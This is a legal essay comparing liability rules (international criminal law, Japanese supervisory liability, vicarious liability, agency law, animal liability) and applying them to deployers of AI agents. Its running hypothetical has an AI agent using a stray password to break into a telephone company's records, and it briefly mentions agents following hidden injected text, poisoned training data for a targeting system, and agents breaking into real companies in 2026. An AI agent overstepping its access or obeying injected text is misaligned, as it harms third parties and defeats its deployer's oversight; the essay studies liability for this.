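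The International Criminal Court (ICC) relied on the article in 2008 in the case against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo Chui, who led two militias in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They were charged over a February 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro that killed about 200 civilians. The judges rejected a test that counted only those who physically carry out a crime as principals, because it could not account for people who commit crimes through others. They also rejected a test based on the defendant's attitude to the crime, because the Statute treats some people who deliberately further a group's crimes as accessories. They adopted a test based on control over the crime, citing Roxin.

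A passage quoted by the Case Matrix Network, a resource on international criminal law, compares the subordinate to "a mere gear in a giant machine". The organisation must be large enough to replace anyone who disobeys. But in Ituri, some fighters took orders only from leaders of their own ethnic group, so neither man controlled all the attackers. The judges therefore combined two parts of the article. Each leader had acted through his own fighters and jointly with the other leader, so each answered for both militias. Katanga's lawyers objected that the article reads "jointly with another or through another person", not "and", but the judges answered that "or" can also mean "possibly both".

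That decision sent the case to trial, where the theory was less successful. According to the ICC's summary of the later judgment, the trial judges separated the two cases in November 2012 and gave notice that they might treat Katanga as an accessory. A month later they acquitted Ngudjolo. In 2014 they convicted Katanga only as an accessory, because the evidence did not show that he could give orders throughout the militia and have them carried out. The book chapter *Co-Perpetration* discusses a broader complaint from critics, that the court had given a single legal culture too much influence over international law by adopting Roxin's theory.

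### Four crimes involving AI

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, applies these rules to four invented cases:

- A cyberwarfare specialist secretly corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. The enemy uses the system unawares, and it strikes civilians, as he intended.
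- A general knows that an autonomous weapon has mistaken civilians for fighters before. Under pressure for results, he lets it operate independently in a city, and it destroys a school.
- A software engineer at an intelligence agency designs a social media algorithm to spread posts that incite violence against a minority, and riots follow.
- An intelligence officer oversees a surveillance system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. He knows that it is biased and open to misuse, and the government later uses its output to detain members of the group arbitrarily.

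Several scholars think that perpetration through another person suits the first two cases, with the AI system in the role of the innocent agent. The words "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" seem to help. Coco disagrees, because an AI system is not a person. People may use a human being like an instrument, but an AI system simply is one. The specialist is therefore a direct perpetrator, much as if he had pulled a trigger, provided that corrupting the data counts as an attack. Coco concedes that little depends on the label, since he is a perpetrator either way. (The specialist did also use people, namely the enemy soldiers who deployed the weapon without knowing what he had done to it.)

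The general's guilt depends on his state of mind. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the International Criminal Court has required near certainty that the crime will follow. A general who knows that the weapon sometimes makes mistakes may not meet that standard. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, so under its case law he could be guilty as a perpetrator. Negligence is generally not enough for a war crime, so a general who had never thought about the weapon's errors would probably not be guilty.

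In the other two cases, humans commit the final crimes. The engineer may be guilty of instigating them if the algorithm influenced the rioters. The officer may have aided persecution, but the Rome Statute requires a helper to act for the purpose of assisting the crime. Other international courts have accepted knowledge as enough. Coco points out that accessory liability fails if an autonomous system does everything, because then nobody has committed a crime.

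### How much control a deployer has

A control test is attractive for AI agents because it makes the intermediary's innocence irrelevant, so a court would not have to decide whether the agent knew what it was doing. The organisational route seems especially well suited to software. If one copy of an agent refuses an order, the deployer can start another or switch to a different model, and employment law does not protect any of the copies.

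Coco's objection to the word "person" would probably apply in Germany too, since lawyers there read "another" in section 25(1) as another human being. But the objection does not help the manager in version A of the debt-collection case. He controls the intrusion because he ordered the agent to enter the telephone company's records and expects it to do so. A German court could therefore treat him as having committed the intrusion himself, using the agent as a tool.

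Version C, in which nobody at the firm expected or intended the break-in, is much harder to fit into the theory. The East German leaders knew what would happen at the border when they gave their orders, whereas the debt-collection firm gave its agent a lawful goal and let it choose the method. The firm could have prevented the break-in by blocking the connection, but the power to prevent an act is not control over it in Roxin's sense. If it were, every careless supervisor would be a perpetrator. The more freedom an agent has to choose its methods, the more easily its deployer can claim that nobody controlled the crime.

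Version B falls in between, because the manager suspected that the agent might break in somewhere. German law is harsher here than English law, because it generally treats a person as intending a result he recognises as possible and accepts. The prosecution would still have to show that he accepted a break-in rather than trusting that none would happen. If he has avoided looking at the logs, the prosecution cannot use them to show that he knew more.

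Two rules that Coco describes come closer to requiring oversight. A user may be a perpetrator by omission if he realises that an AI system is causing unlawful harm, has a duty to stop it and deliberately does nothing. This gives him a strong reason to act on what he has seen, but not to check what the system is doing. International law also holds superiors responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, in some cases even if they did not know of the crimes but should have. This gives a commander a reason to find out what his troops are doing, but the rule applies only if a subordinate commits a crime, which an AI agent cannot do.

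## The railway and the man with dementia: when supervisors pay

Private law also holds supervisors liable for harm done by a child or an adult without legal capacity in their charge, even if that person committed no crime. This rule, called supervisory liability, often excuses supervisors who can prove they took proper care. Japan's best-known case on the subject began on 7 December 2007, when a train killed a 91-year-old man with dementia. The railway company, JR Tokai, sued his family for the cost of the delays.

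The man lived in the town of Obu with his wife, who was 85 and could walk only by holding on to something. Cleary describes how the family looked after him in *The Law of Liability in Contemporary in Japan to Third-Parties for Damages*. The eldest son lived in Yokohama and visited about three times a month, but the son's wife had moved to Obu and came to the house every day. The man had gone missing twice, in 2005 and 2006. After the second time, the son fitted the front door with a sensor that rang a chime at his mother's bedside, and the daughter-in-law sewed her telephone number onto the man's clothes. A second door, which led out through a former office, also had a sensor from when the family had customers, but they kept it switched off because he went in and out so often.

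On the day of the accident he came home from a day centre at about half past four. His daughter-in-law went to clean up a cardboard box he had urinated in, his wife dozed off, and he left through the office. He had no money on him, but he apparently got past the ticket barrier and rode one stop. The first appeal court inferred that he then opened an unlocked gate at the end of the platform and climbed down to urinate. The accident delayed 20 trains by about two hours. JR Tokai lost 7,197,740 yen (roughly $65,000 at the time), including about three-quarters that it paid another railway to carry its passengers.

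### Three courts, three answers

Under Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently harms another person must pay damages. Articles 712 and 713 exempt children who are too young to understand their responsibility and people who cannot understand it because of a mental disability. Under Article 714, whoever has a legal duty to supervise the exempt person is liable instead, unless the supervisor proves that he did not neglect the duty or that the harm would have happened anyway. The same applies to anyone who supervises on the legal supervisor's behalf.

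JR Tokai could therefore sue the relatives under Article 709, by proving that they could have foreseen and prevented this kind of accident, or under Article 714, by proving only that they were supervisors. Under Article 714, the relatives then had to prove that they had taken proper care. Yoshimura, in *監督義務者責任（民法714条）の再検討* ("Supervisors' liability reconsidered"), explains that this duty covers supervision in general, not just preventing one particular act. For that reason, some scholars regard Article 714 as closer to an employer's vicarious liability than to liability for one's own fault.

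In August 2013 the trial court ordered the wife and the eldest son to pay the full sum. It found the wife negligent for dozing off. It treated the son as a supervisor because he had taken the lead in family decisions, and it blamed him for leaving the office sensor off and not hiring a helper. Families, carers and doctors attacked the ruling, saying the court did not understand what care at home is like, according to Kusumoto's *認知症の人による不法行為についての家族の民法714条責任* ("Families' liability under Article 714 for torts by people with dementia").

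The Nagoya High Court's appeal judgment (2014) cleared the son and halved the award, leaving the wife alone liable for 3,598,870 yen. The court found that nobody in the family was negligent under Article 709, because they could not have foreseen the accident. The old man had never walked onto a railway line, and since his last disappearance he had not tried to take a train or headed for the station. But the court held that a wife who lives with her husband is his legal supervisor, and that she had not proved proper care. It called the family's care quite thorough but faulted her for leaving the office sensor off when she could easily have switched it on. The family argued that the constant ringing would have upset him, and the court answered that they could have bought a sensor with a volume control.

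The court halved the award although it did not find the railway at fault. It took into account the wife's efforts, the railway's size, and the likelihood that closer monitoring at the stations or a locked platform gate would have saved the man. It also noted that he had owned land and more than 50 million yen in financial assets, half of which his wife stood to inherit.

On 1 March 2016 the Supreme Court dismissed the whole claim, holding that neither the wife nor the son was a legal supervisor. A statute had once obliged the custodian of a mentally ill person, often the spouse, to prevent that person from harming others, but a 1999 amendment removed this obligation. The High Court had also relied on the duty of spouses to help each other, but the Supreme Court held that they owe this duty only to each other, not to outsiders such as a railway company.

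A relative could still count as the equivalent of a legal supervisor. According to Hosono (2016), in *ＪＲ認知症事故訴訟の最高裁判決を受けて* ("After the Supreme Court's judgment in the JR dementia case"), the relative must actually be supervising the person to prevent harm to others, in a way that goes beyond keeping an eye on him and amounts to having taken on the duty. Library of Congress' *Japan* (2016) says courts should consider the carer's own health and circumstances, how closely the two are related, whether they live together or how often they meet, whether the carer handles the patient's money, the patient's problem behaviour, and the care he receives. The wife needed care herself and could not have stopped her husband, and the son lived too far away, so JR Tokai recovered nothing.

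### A penalty for careful relatives

The result was humane, because a widow of over 90 did not have to pay a railway company, but the court's test is harder to defend. Someone who lives with the patient, manages his money and responds to his wandering meets most of its conditions, while a relative who stays away meets none. Matsuzawa (2019), in *認知症と損害賠償* ("Dementia and damages"), reports the criticism that closer care brings a greater risk of liability. He doubts that the court meant to send that message and expects that few carers will qualify as supervisors. But the daughter-in-law, whom JR Tokai did not sue, did most of the daily work, and on these criteria she looks more like a supervisor than her husband does.

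Justices Okabe and Otani reached the same result with better reasoning. They thought the son was equivalent to a legal supervisor but had done what the duty required. Okabe thought the arrangements that made the son a supervisor, such as day care six times a week and his wife's help, also showed that he had supervised properly. On this approach, a relative who does more is more likely to count as a supervisor but also more likely to have a defence.

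Matsuzawa would rather leave such cases to Article 709. If a man with dementia has already had dangerous falls on the family's bicycle, relatives who don't lock it up or get rid of it should pay if he runs somebody over. If nothing of the kind has happened before, they should owe nothing. This is fair to families but hard on the first victim, who gets nothing from the cyclist either, because Article 713 exempts him from liability. A report on Japanese law for the Association Henri Capitant (2022) mentions scholars who want to revise that exemption for adults. Some Japanese towns have started to arrange liability insurance for residents with dementia, so that victims are compensated without the relatives having to pay.

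### Whose money, and what defence

Other legal systems divide the loss differently between the victim, the supervisor and the person who did the harm. Section 832 of the German Civil Code resembles Article 714. It presumes that parents and other legal supervisors were at fault, but they can avoid liability by proving that they supervised properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. The supervision required depends on the child. In 2012 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the parents of a 13-year-old who had illegally shared music files were not liable. They had told him not to, he was normally obedient, and they did not have to check his computer without a specific reason for suspicion.

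France had a similar rule until the *Bertrand* judgment of its highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (1997). A 12-year-old on a bicycle had collided with a motorcyclist, who sued the boy's father (Dercourt's teaching file, *La responsabilité des parents du fait de leur enfant mineur*). The father complained that the lower court had not examined whether he had supervised his son badly. The Cour de cassation held that it did not need to, because only the victim's own fault or *force majeure*, an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, would free him from liability. In a case about an improvised ball game, the Cour de cassation (2002) added that parents can be liable even if the child did nothing wrong. University of Texas' *Cour de Cassation — Tort Law — Responsibility for the conduct of others* summarises a decision that held parents liable for what their son did while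 a medical and teaching centre was looking after him.

In Japan, an 11-year-old practising free kicks in a school playground sent the ball into the road, and an elderly motorcyclist fell while avoiding it and later died. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the parents were not liable, because they had brought the boy up properly and kicking a ball at a goal is not normally dangerous. In France they would very probably have had to pay damages.

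In the United States, parents are liable mainly for their own negligence. The usual example is a parent who knows that a child tends to attack others, has the chance to restrain him and does nothing. The victim has to prove all this. Almost every state has added a statute that makes parents pay for some deliberate damage without proof that they were at fault, usually up to a limit. California's statute covers wilful misconduct, with a cap that started at $25,000 per wrongful act and that the state adjusts for inflation.

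Common-law countries can be lenient with parents partly because the victim may sue the child. In *Garratt v Dailey* (1955) the Supreme Court of Washington held that a five-year-old boy who had pulled a chair away was liable for battery if he knew that a woman was about to sit down on it. Courts generally judge a child's negligence by what they can expect of a child that age, but they make little allowance for mental illness. In *Dunnage v Randall* (2015) a man in a psychotic state set himself alight with petrol and burned the nephew who was trying to stop him. The English Court of Appeal applied the standard of a reasonable person, and the man's household insurance had to cover the nephew's injuries.

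Under that rule JR Tokai could have claimed against the old man's estate, which was easily large enough. French law would also have allowed a claim against him, because mental illness has not been a defence to civil liability there since 1968. German law generally exempts people without capacity, but section 829 of its Civil Code lets a court order them to pay when the supervisor doesn't and fairness requires it. Under any of these rules, the railway could have recovered its loss without a judge having to examine his wife's use of door chimes. These rules don't help the victim of an AI agent, because nobody can sue the agent itself.

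### Does liability change supervision?

It is hard to show that a legal rule makes parents more careful. Some of the better evidence comes from a narrow kind of American law that makes adults criminally liable for leaving a gun where a child can reach it. Cummings and colleagues (1997), in *State Gun Safe Storage Laws and Child Mortality Due to Firearms*, compared deaths before and after 12 states passed such laws, allowing for national trends. Accidental shooting deaths among children under 15 were 23% lower while the laws were in force.

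Webster and Starnes (2000) repeated the analysis in *Reexamining the Association Between Child Access Prevention Gun Laws and Unintentional Shooting Deaths of Children*, with 15 states and data up to 1997. Deaths fell by 17% on average, but they fell by 51% in Florida, and there was no statistically significant effect in the other 14 states. Florida was one of only three states where a violation could be a felony. The researchers counted deaths but did not measure how parents stored their guns, so they could not show directly that parents had changed their habits.

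These results concern criminal penalties and one simple precaution, so they don't apply directly to a civil claim for a broken window. But they suggest that a law can fail to change behaviour even when it specifies exactly what people must do.

### Supervising an AI agent

Suppose a legislature applied Article 714 to deployers. In version C of the debt-collection case, where nobody at the firm expected the break-in, the telephone company would have to show that the firm's agent got into the company's records and caused the loss. The firm would then have to prove that it had supervised the agent properly. Keeping no logs would therefore make the firm's defence harder, whereas under ordinary negligence law it makes the telephone company's case harder to prove. The manager in version B, who avoided finding out what the agent was doing, would lack the evidence he needed for his defence.

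This works only if courts sometimes accept the defence. Matsuzawa notes that people whom a court has classified as supervisors usually find it very hard to prove proper care, and the wife lost in the High Court despite a long record of it. If courts treat every accident as proof of inadequate supervision, the rule is in effect strict liability. Deployers would still have a reason to prevent accidents, but less reason to document their efforts, because a log showing an unanswered alarm could only harm them.

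The Supreme Court's test would be a bad model for AI agents because it would discourage firms from supervising them. A firm that reviews its agent's actions every morning and approves the risky ones has plainly taken on supervision, but a firm that hands over its passwords and never checks on the agent has not, and could argue that it was never a supervisor. Relatives will usually have reasons to look after an old man even if a judgment discourages it, but a company may well stop checking its agent if its lawyers advise it to. Parents in Germany cannot escape section 832 by ignoring their children, and a deployer's duty should likewise begin when it puts the agent to work, whether or not it ever supervises.

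The reasons for sparing the family are also weaker for a firm. Justice Kiuchi, another member of the court, warned that supervisors who could be held liable would restrict the lives of the people in their care. That is a serious concern when a man with dementia might be locked up, but a firm that blocks its agent from most of the internet mainly makes the agent less useful. The wife was physically unable to supervise her husband, and she had not chosen his illness. A firm that starts a thousand agents with one employee to watch them chose that number, so it should not be excused because it had too many to supervise.

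What the duty would require is less clear, but the High Court's judgment is a reasonable place to start. The court expected the family to know when the man left the house, but did not expect his wife to watch him every second. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a limit on the systems it can reach and an alert when it tries to go beyond them. After the man's second disappearance, the family also set a good example by finding out how he had got out and putting a sensor on that door. A deployer whose agent has already used a password it was not given should do at least as much before running it again.

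Security alerts that go off all day are a nuisance, much as the office sensor was, and a tired employee may switch them off, as the family did. A court could reasonably give the same answer as the High Court, that the deployer should have adjusted the alarm instead of silencing it.

A deployer such as a debt-collection firm should have to do more than give its agent a standing instruction not to access other people's systems. The German parents could rely on a warning because their son was normally obedient and nothing suggested that he would ignore it. But in version D the agent follows a stranger's hidden text instead of its instructions, and in 2026 agents broke into real companies without any such text. A deployer who knows this has a specific reason for suspicion, which the parents lacked, and would need to block the connection or at least check where the agent had been.

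## Moffatt v Air Canada: employers, chatbots and vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer usually has to pay for the torts its employees commit at work. Unlike a Japanese or German supervisor, it cannot avoid liability by proving that it supervised them properly. Moffatt v Air Canada, the best-known decision about a company's chatbot, held the company liable without using this rule, even though the rule seems an obvious fit for software that does an employee's job.

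Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full fare both ways and applied for the discount within the week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

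Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been bad even for a human employee, because employers are liable for what their staff carelessly tell customers.

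Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and its answer as Air Canada's own statement. That made the case one of negligent misrepresentation, a tort that requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. He found all of these and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (It should have been ten dollars more, because he added up the original fares wrongly.)

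The airline was therefore liable for its own carelessness, and Rivers did not have to decide whether a chatbot can commit a tort. He said little about what Air Canada had done carelessly. The airline gave him no information about how the chatbot worked or had been tested, and he seems to have inferred a lack of care from the wrong answer and the page that contradicted it. In a message to a mailing list, the law professor Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. An airline with thorough test records might have won, whereas training records would not have helped if a well-trained human clerk had carelessly given the same answer.

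### The missing tort

A claimant who relies on vicarious liability has to show that an employee committed a tort and that the tort was closely enough connected with the job. An employer is liable if its van driver runs over a cyclist while delivering parcels, but usually not if the driver had borrowed the van on a Sunday to move a friend's sofa. English courts also accept some relationships that closely resemble employment. Australia's highest court refused to go that far in *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024), so a Catholic diocese was not vicariously liable for sexual abuse by a priest who was not its employee.

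Courts and scholars have given several reasons for making a blameless employer pay. The person who did the harm often has no money. *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird* (Gomes and Mohseni, 2025) makes this point about abuse in institutions. The employer can control how its employees work. It also profits from an activity that carries certain risks, so it should pay when those risks lead to harm. These reasons apply at least as strongly to the deployer of an AI agent. The agent owns nothing, and the deployer put it to work for its own benefit and can restrict it more tightly than an employer can restrict any employee.

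Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because the agent commits no tort. In criminal law, an intermediary's innocence helps to make the person behind the act a perpetrator. Catherine Michael, for example, was guilty of murder through an innocent boy. Under vicarious liability, by contrast, the employer answers for a liability that the employee has incurred, so if the employee has incurred none, the employer is not vicariously liable. According to the Australian Government Solicitor's (2024) summary, the majority in *Bird* defined true vicarious liability as attributing the wrongdoer's liability to the defendant, and not the wrongdoer's acts. Even if the logs show what an AI agent did, the agent has no liability to attribute to a defendant.

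Suppose the debt-collection firm had given the job to a clerk, who found the password and copied the addresses from the telephone company's records. He would very probably have committed a tort, such as breach of confidence, and because he was doing the firm's work, the firm would probably have had to pay, however well it had trained him. In version C, where an AI agent does the same thing and nobody at the firm expected it to, the telephone company has to show that the firm itself was at fault, so replacing the clerk with software makes the firm harder to sue.

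### The Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that result as current English law. In its legal statement of July 2026, Lavy and colleagues conclude that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this is because a party can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is itself liable, and an AI is not a legal person. The statement does not bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive.

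Under the statement, a deployer can still be liable in several other ways. An employer is vicariously liable for a human employee who uses AI carelessly. This covers much of version B, because a manager who suspects that the agent may break in somewhere and uses it anyway is probably careless. The telephone company would still have to show that he owed it a duty of care, which English courts are slow to recognise when the loss is purely financial. In version A, the manager committed a tort himself by ordering the break-in, so the firm is vicariously liable in the ordinary way.

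A deployer can also be negligent in its own right. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a court will often need to consider which system the defendant tested and deployed, whether it took reasonable steps to choose it, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The deployer will not escape liability merely because the AI made the last decision. The statement compares an autonomous system with a child, whose acts, even deliberate ones, usually do not break the chain of causation. *Michael* reached much the same result in 1840.

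Missing logs may help the claimant as well. When a defendant's breach of duty has made something difficult to prove, English courts judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically. The statement suggests using this principle against a developer who should have made a system record certain inputs but did not. This would remove part of the advantage a firm gains from not knowing what its agent did, but only if the firm had a duty to keep the records.

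Some duties are non-delegable, meaning that the person who owes them must answer for a breach even after giving the work to someone else. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients proper treatment. In the statement's example, an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool from an outside developer, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is part of the care the trust took on. Mishcon de Reya reports that someone who owes such a duty is likely to be liable even if allowing the use of AI was not negligent.

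A non-delegable duty is the closest English law comes to making a blameless deployer pay for an AI system's mistake. It is normally a duty to see that care is taken. In the NHS example there may well be a careless developer, but if the developer was careful too, it is less clear what the trust has breached. The duty also protects only people in a particular relationship with the defendant, such as patients or employees. The telephone company could not rely on one because it is a stranger to the debt-collection firm.

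Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting of the UKJT legal statement, said at its launch that in the real world there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI, the Law Gazette reported. He acknowledged a gap where that decision was reasonable. Strict product liability applies mainly to AI built into physical products. Where it doesn't apply and nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to the statement as quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). In version C, the harm would fall on the telephone company.

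Moffatt would probably have won in England too. Whittaker reports that a company will generally be liable for a negligent misrepresentation if it held out the chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Holding out works for statements because a customer reasonably assumes that a company's chatbot represents it. It would do little to help the telephone company, which did not rely on any statement and did not know that the agent existed.

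### The employer's own tort

English law once came close to a theory that would have suited AI agents better. Mrs Broom worked in a beer and wine house that her husband managed, and she fell through a trapdoor he was responsible for keeping closed. A wife could not then sue her husband in tort, so she sued their employer, as LawTeacher's *Broom v Morgan* (2018) recounts. The employer argued that it could not be vicariously liable for a man who was not liable himself.

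The Court of Appeal found for the wife in 1953. According to a summary of *Broom v Morgan*, Lord Justice Denning held that the employer was liable for its own failure to see that its work was done carefully, and that the husband's immunity made no difference. This is the "master's tort" theory. On the rival "servant's tort" theory, the employer is liable for the employee's wrong. Denning also gave a safer reason, which holds even on the servant's tort theory. The husband had broken a duty to his wife and was merely protected from being sued for it, so he had still committed a wrong for which the employer could be liable.

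That second reason does not help a claimant against the deployer of an AI agent, because the agent, unlike the husband, has neither a duty nor an immunity. The first reason would help, but the House of Lords rejected it three years later in *Staveley Iron v Jones*, a case about a crane driver. Their Lordships saw no basis for holding the driver's employer vicariously liable if the driver had not been negligent. *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* (2019) treats the dispute between the two theories as part of the reason the modern law is still incoherent, and lists later judges and scholars who have supported Denning's side.

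Both theories appear in the High Court of Australia's *Darling Island Stevedoring and Lighterage Company Limited v Long* (1957). Alfred Long, a wharf labourer in Sydney, alleged that he was thrown into a ship's hold because nobody had bolted down a hatch beam. The regulations put the duty to secure the beam on the person in charge on the spot, a foreman, and not on the company. Justice Fullagar described vicarious liability as liability for a duty "resting on another and broken by another". Justices Kitto and Taylor thought that the law attributes the employee's conduct to the employer, but not its wrongfulness, so the employer is liable only if that conduct breaches the employer's own duty. All five judges ruled against Long. Kitto and Taylor did so because, although leaving the beam loose counted as the company's own conduct, the company had no duty under the regulations.

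The approach of Kitto and Taylor would work quite well for AI agents. A court would treat the firm in version C as if it had used the stray password itself, and then ask whether the firm may do that to a telephone company, which it plainly may not. The telephone company would not have to prove that anyone had supervised the agent badly. But *Bird* has since narrowed this approach in Australia. The majority dealt with the attribution of acts under agency law and reserved the term "vicarious liability" for the attribution of liability.

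### Agents in American law

The *Restatement of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of judge-made law, is the usual American reference on agency law. It says an agency relationship exists only if the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree to anything, and the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them.

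An American lawsuit is testing how agency law applies to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. Some rejections came within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) explains that federal discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer. Mobley argued that employers had made Workday their agent by letting its software screen applicants.

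Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024. She let the agency theory go ahead for claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, even unintentionally. In her view, Workday's software did more than apply the employers' criteria by rote, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. A spreadsheet's maker would not become an agent because an employer used it to filter out everyone over forty. She also rejected an argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026).

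In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period. No court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone. Flanagan (2026) reported in July, in *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*, that the judge had ordered Workday to hand over a list of the customers that use its AI hiring tools. In September Chang still expected the case to take up to a few years to reach summary judgment, the stage at which a judge can decide it without a trial.

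In Chang's argument the agent is Workday, although Chang ends by writing that "the algorithm was always the agent". Workday is a company, so it can agree to act for an employer, owe duties and pay damages. *Mobley* therefore shows how a developer may become liable alongside its customers, but it doesn't settle what happens when a firm runs an AI agent itself. Chang accepts that a publisher that merely releases a model for others to run is nobody's agent, so in that case only the deployer is left to answer for any harm.

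Chang's treatment of control is more useful for deployers. Chang argues that an employer that cannot see inside Workday's software can still control its supposed agent, because a right to control is enough even if the employer hardly ever uses it. Employers can switch features off, audit the results, overrule individual decisions or end the contract. On this view, a firm cannot escape a finding of control by leaving its agent unsupervised. The Japanese Supreme Court's test for carers, by contrast, depended on who was actually supervising.

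### Treating software like staff

Some scholars would fill the gap by treating AI systems as employees for liability purposes. Anat Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), argues for strict liability by analogy with an employer's liability for its staff. Mihailis Diamantis, in *Employed Algorithms* (2023), would make a company civilly and criminally liable for harm caused by an algorithm it employs, as if a human employee had caused it. The algorithm counts as employed if the company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. He warns that companies otherwise have a reason to automate work to avoid liability, as the debt-collection firm would by replacing its clerk.

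The proposal would give the telephone company in version C the claim it would have had against the clerk's employer. It should count the power to control the algorithm, for Chang's reason that firms could otherwise escape liability by controlling less. It is harder to decide when the software has done something wrong. Using somebody else's password is clearly wrong, because it would be wrong for a clerk. But a diagnostic system may make far fewer mistakes than doctors do, and occasionally make one that no doctor would. The hospital would have to pay the patient if the court compared that single diagnosis with a competent doctor's, but not if it compared the system's whole record with doctors' records. The analogy with employees supports judging the single diagnosis, since a surgeon's good record does not excuse a careless operation.

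Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that because AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, a law that depends on intention may leave the people who use them immune. Without calling the software an employee, they would have the law presume that it intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards. Their principle is that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not reduce anyone's duty of care. Contract law already works in a similar way. A Connecticut statute lets electronic agents make a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did.

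Ayres and Balkin argue mainly that the law considers people's states of mind partly to protect human liberty. Someone who fears punishment for an honest mistake may keep quiet when he has something valuable to say, and a program has no such fear. But a person or a company run by people still has to pay, and may be just as cautious about deploying a useful program. That risk is tolerable when the penalty is damages. In criminal law, where Ayres and Balkin also see the problem, the same approach would mean convicting a careless manager of an offence that Parliament or Congress reserved for people who acted knowingly.

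Ayres and Balkin's usual remedy also falls short of their principle. A deployer that only has to take reasonable care is better off than an employer, which is liable for a clerk's carelessness however careful it was itself. To treat the two equally, the law would have to make the deployer strictly liable whenever its AI agent does something that would be a tort if an employee did it. Ayres and Balkin allow for strict liability in some cases, but they apply a negligence standard in their worked example of defamation.

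All these proposals attribute the agent's acts to somebody without making the agent a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that attribution through agency achieves the practical results that others want from AI personhood. Roman law offers an old and ugly precedent. Slaves were human beings, but the law treated them as property and let people sue their masters instead of them. A master who put a slave in charge of a shop was bound by the contracts the slave made in running it. If a slave injured someone or damaged their property, the master had to pay or hand over the slave.

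A master could limit his loss by handing over the slave, but not in every case. The jurist Ulpian wrote that if a slave killed with his master's knowledge, the master was liable in full, as though he had done the killing himself. Knowledge here included being able to prevent the killing. A master who knew nothing could still surrender the slave and owe no more. The rule would be worse for victims if applied to AI agents, because a copy of the software is worth almost nothing to a telephone company. The firm could also owe less by not reading the logs, since it would then not know about the harm.

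## The circus elephant: strict liability for dangerous animals

Neither an animal nor an AI agent can commit a tort, but an animal's keeper may have to pay for the harm it does, sometimes even if the keeper was not careless. The best-known English example involves a small dog and a circus elephant.

Mr Behrens, who was 30 inches tall and claimed to be the smallest man in the world, appeared with his wife in a booth at the funfair next to Bertram Mills Circus. Several times a day the circus's six Burmese elephants walked past the booth with their trainer and grooms. According to a study aid, *Behrens And Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd*, the couple's manager kept a dog in the pay box, against the circus's rules. It ran out and snapped at an elephant, which turned and chased it. Some of the other elephants followed, and they knocked down the booth. No elephant attacked anyone, but the falling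 booth seriously injured Mrs Behrens.

In January 1957 Mr Justice Devlin held the circus liable, despite its arguments that its elephants were not dangerous and that the accident was the fault of whoever let the dog in. The circus had also argued unsuccessfully, according to the Queen's Bench Division's official report, *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), that the couple had accepted the risk because they knew that elephants passed their booth. Mr Behrens also recovered the earnings he lost while his wife could not perform, because the two depended so much on each other that it was reasonable for him not to work alone.

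Devlin thought this elephant no more dangerous in practice than a cow, but he had to follow an 1890 decision about another trained elephant with no history of violence. He explained that an animal's temper makes no difference. If someone wakes to find an escaped tiger on his bed and has a heart attack, it does not matter that the tiger meant to be friendly. *Lewis v. Oeming* (1983), an Alberta Court of Queen's Bench judgment about a tiger, quotes this explanation.

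### Wild and domestic animals

In the 1890 case, Lord Esher divided animals into two classes. Anyone who keeps an elephant or other wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does. The owner of a sheep, horse or dog is strictly liable only if he knew that this particular animal was dangerous. Lord Esher reasoned that long experience had shown domestic animals to be harmless, generation after generation.

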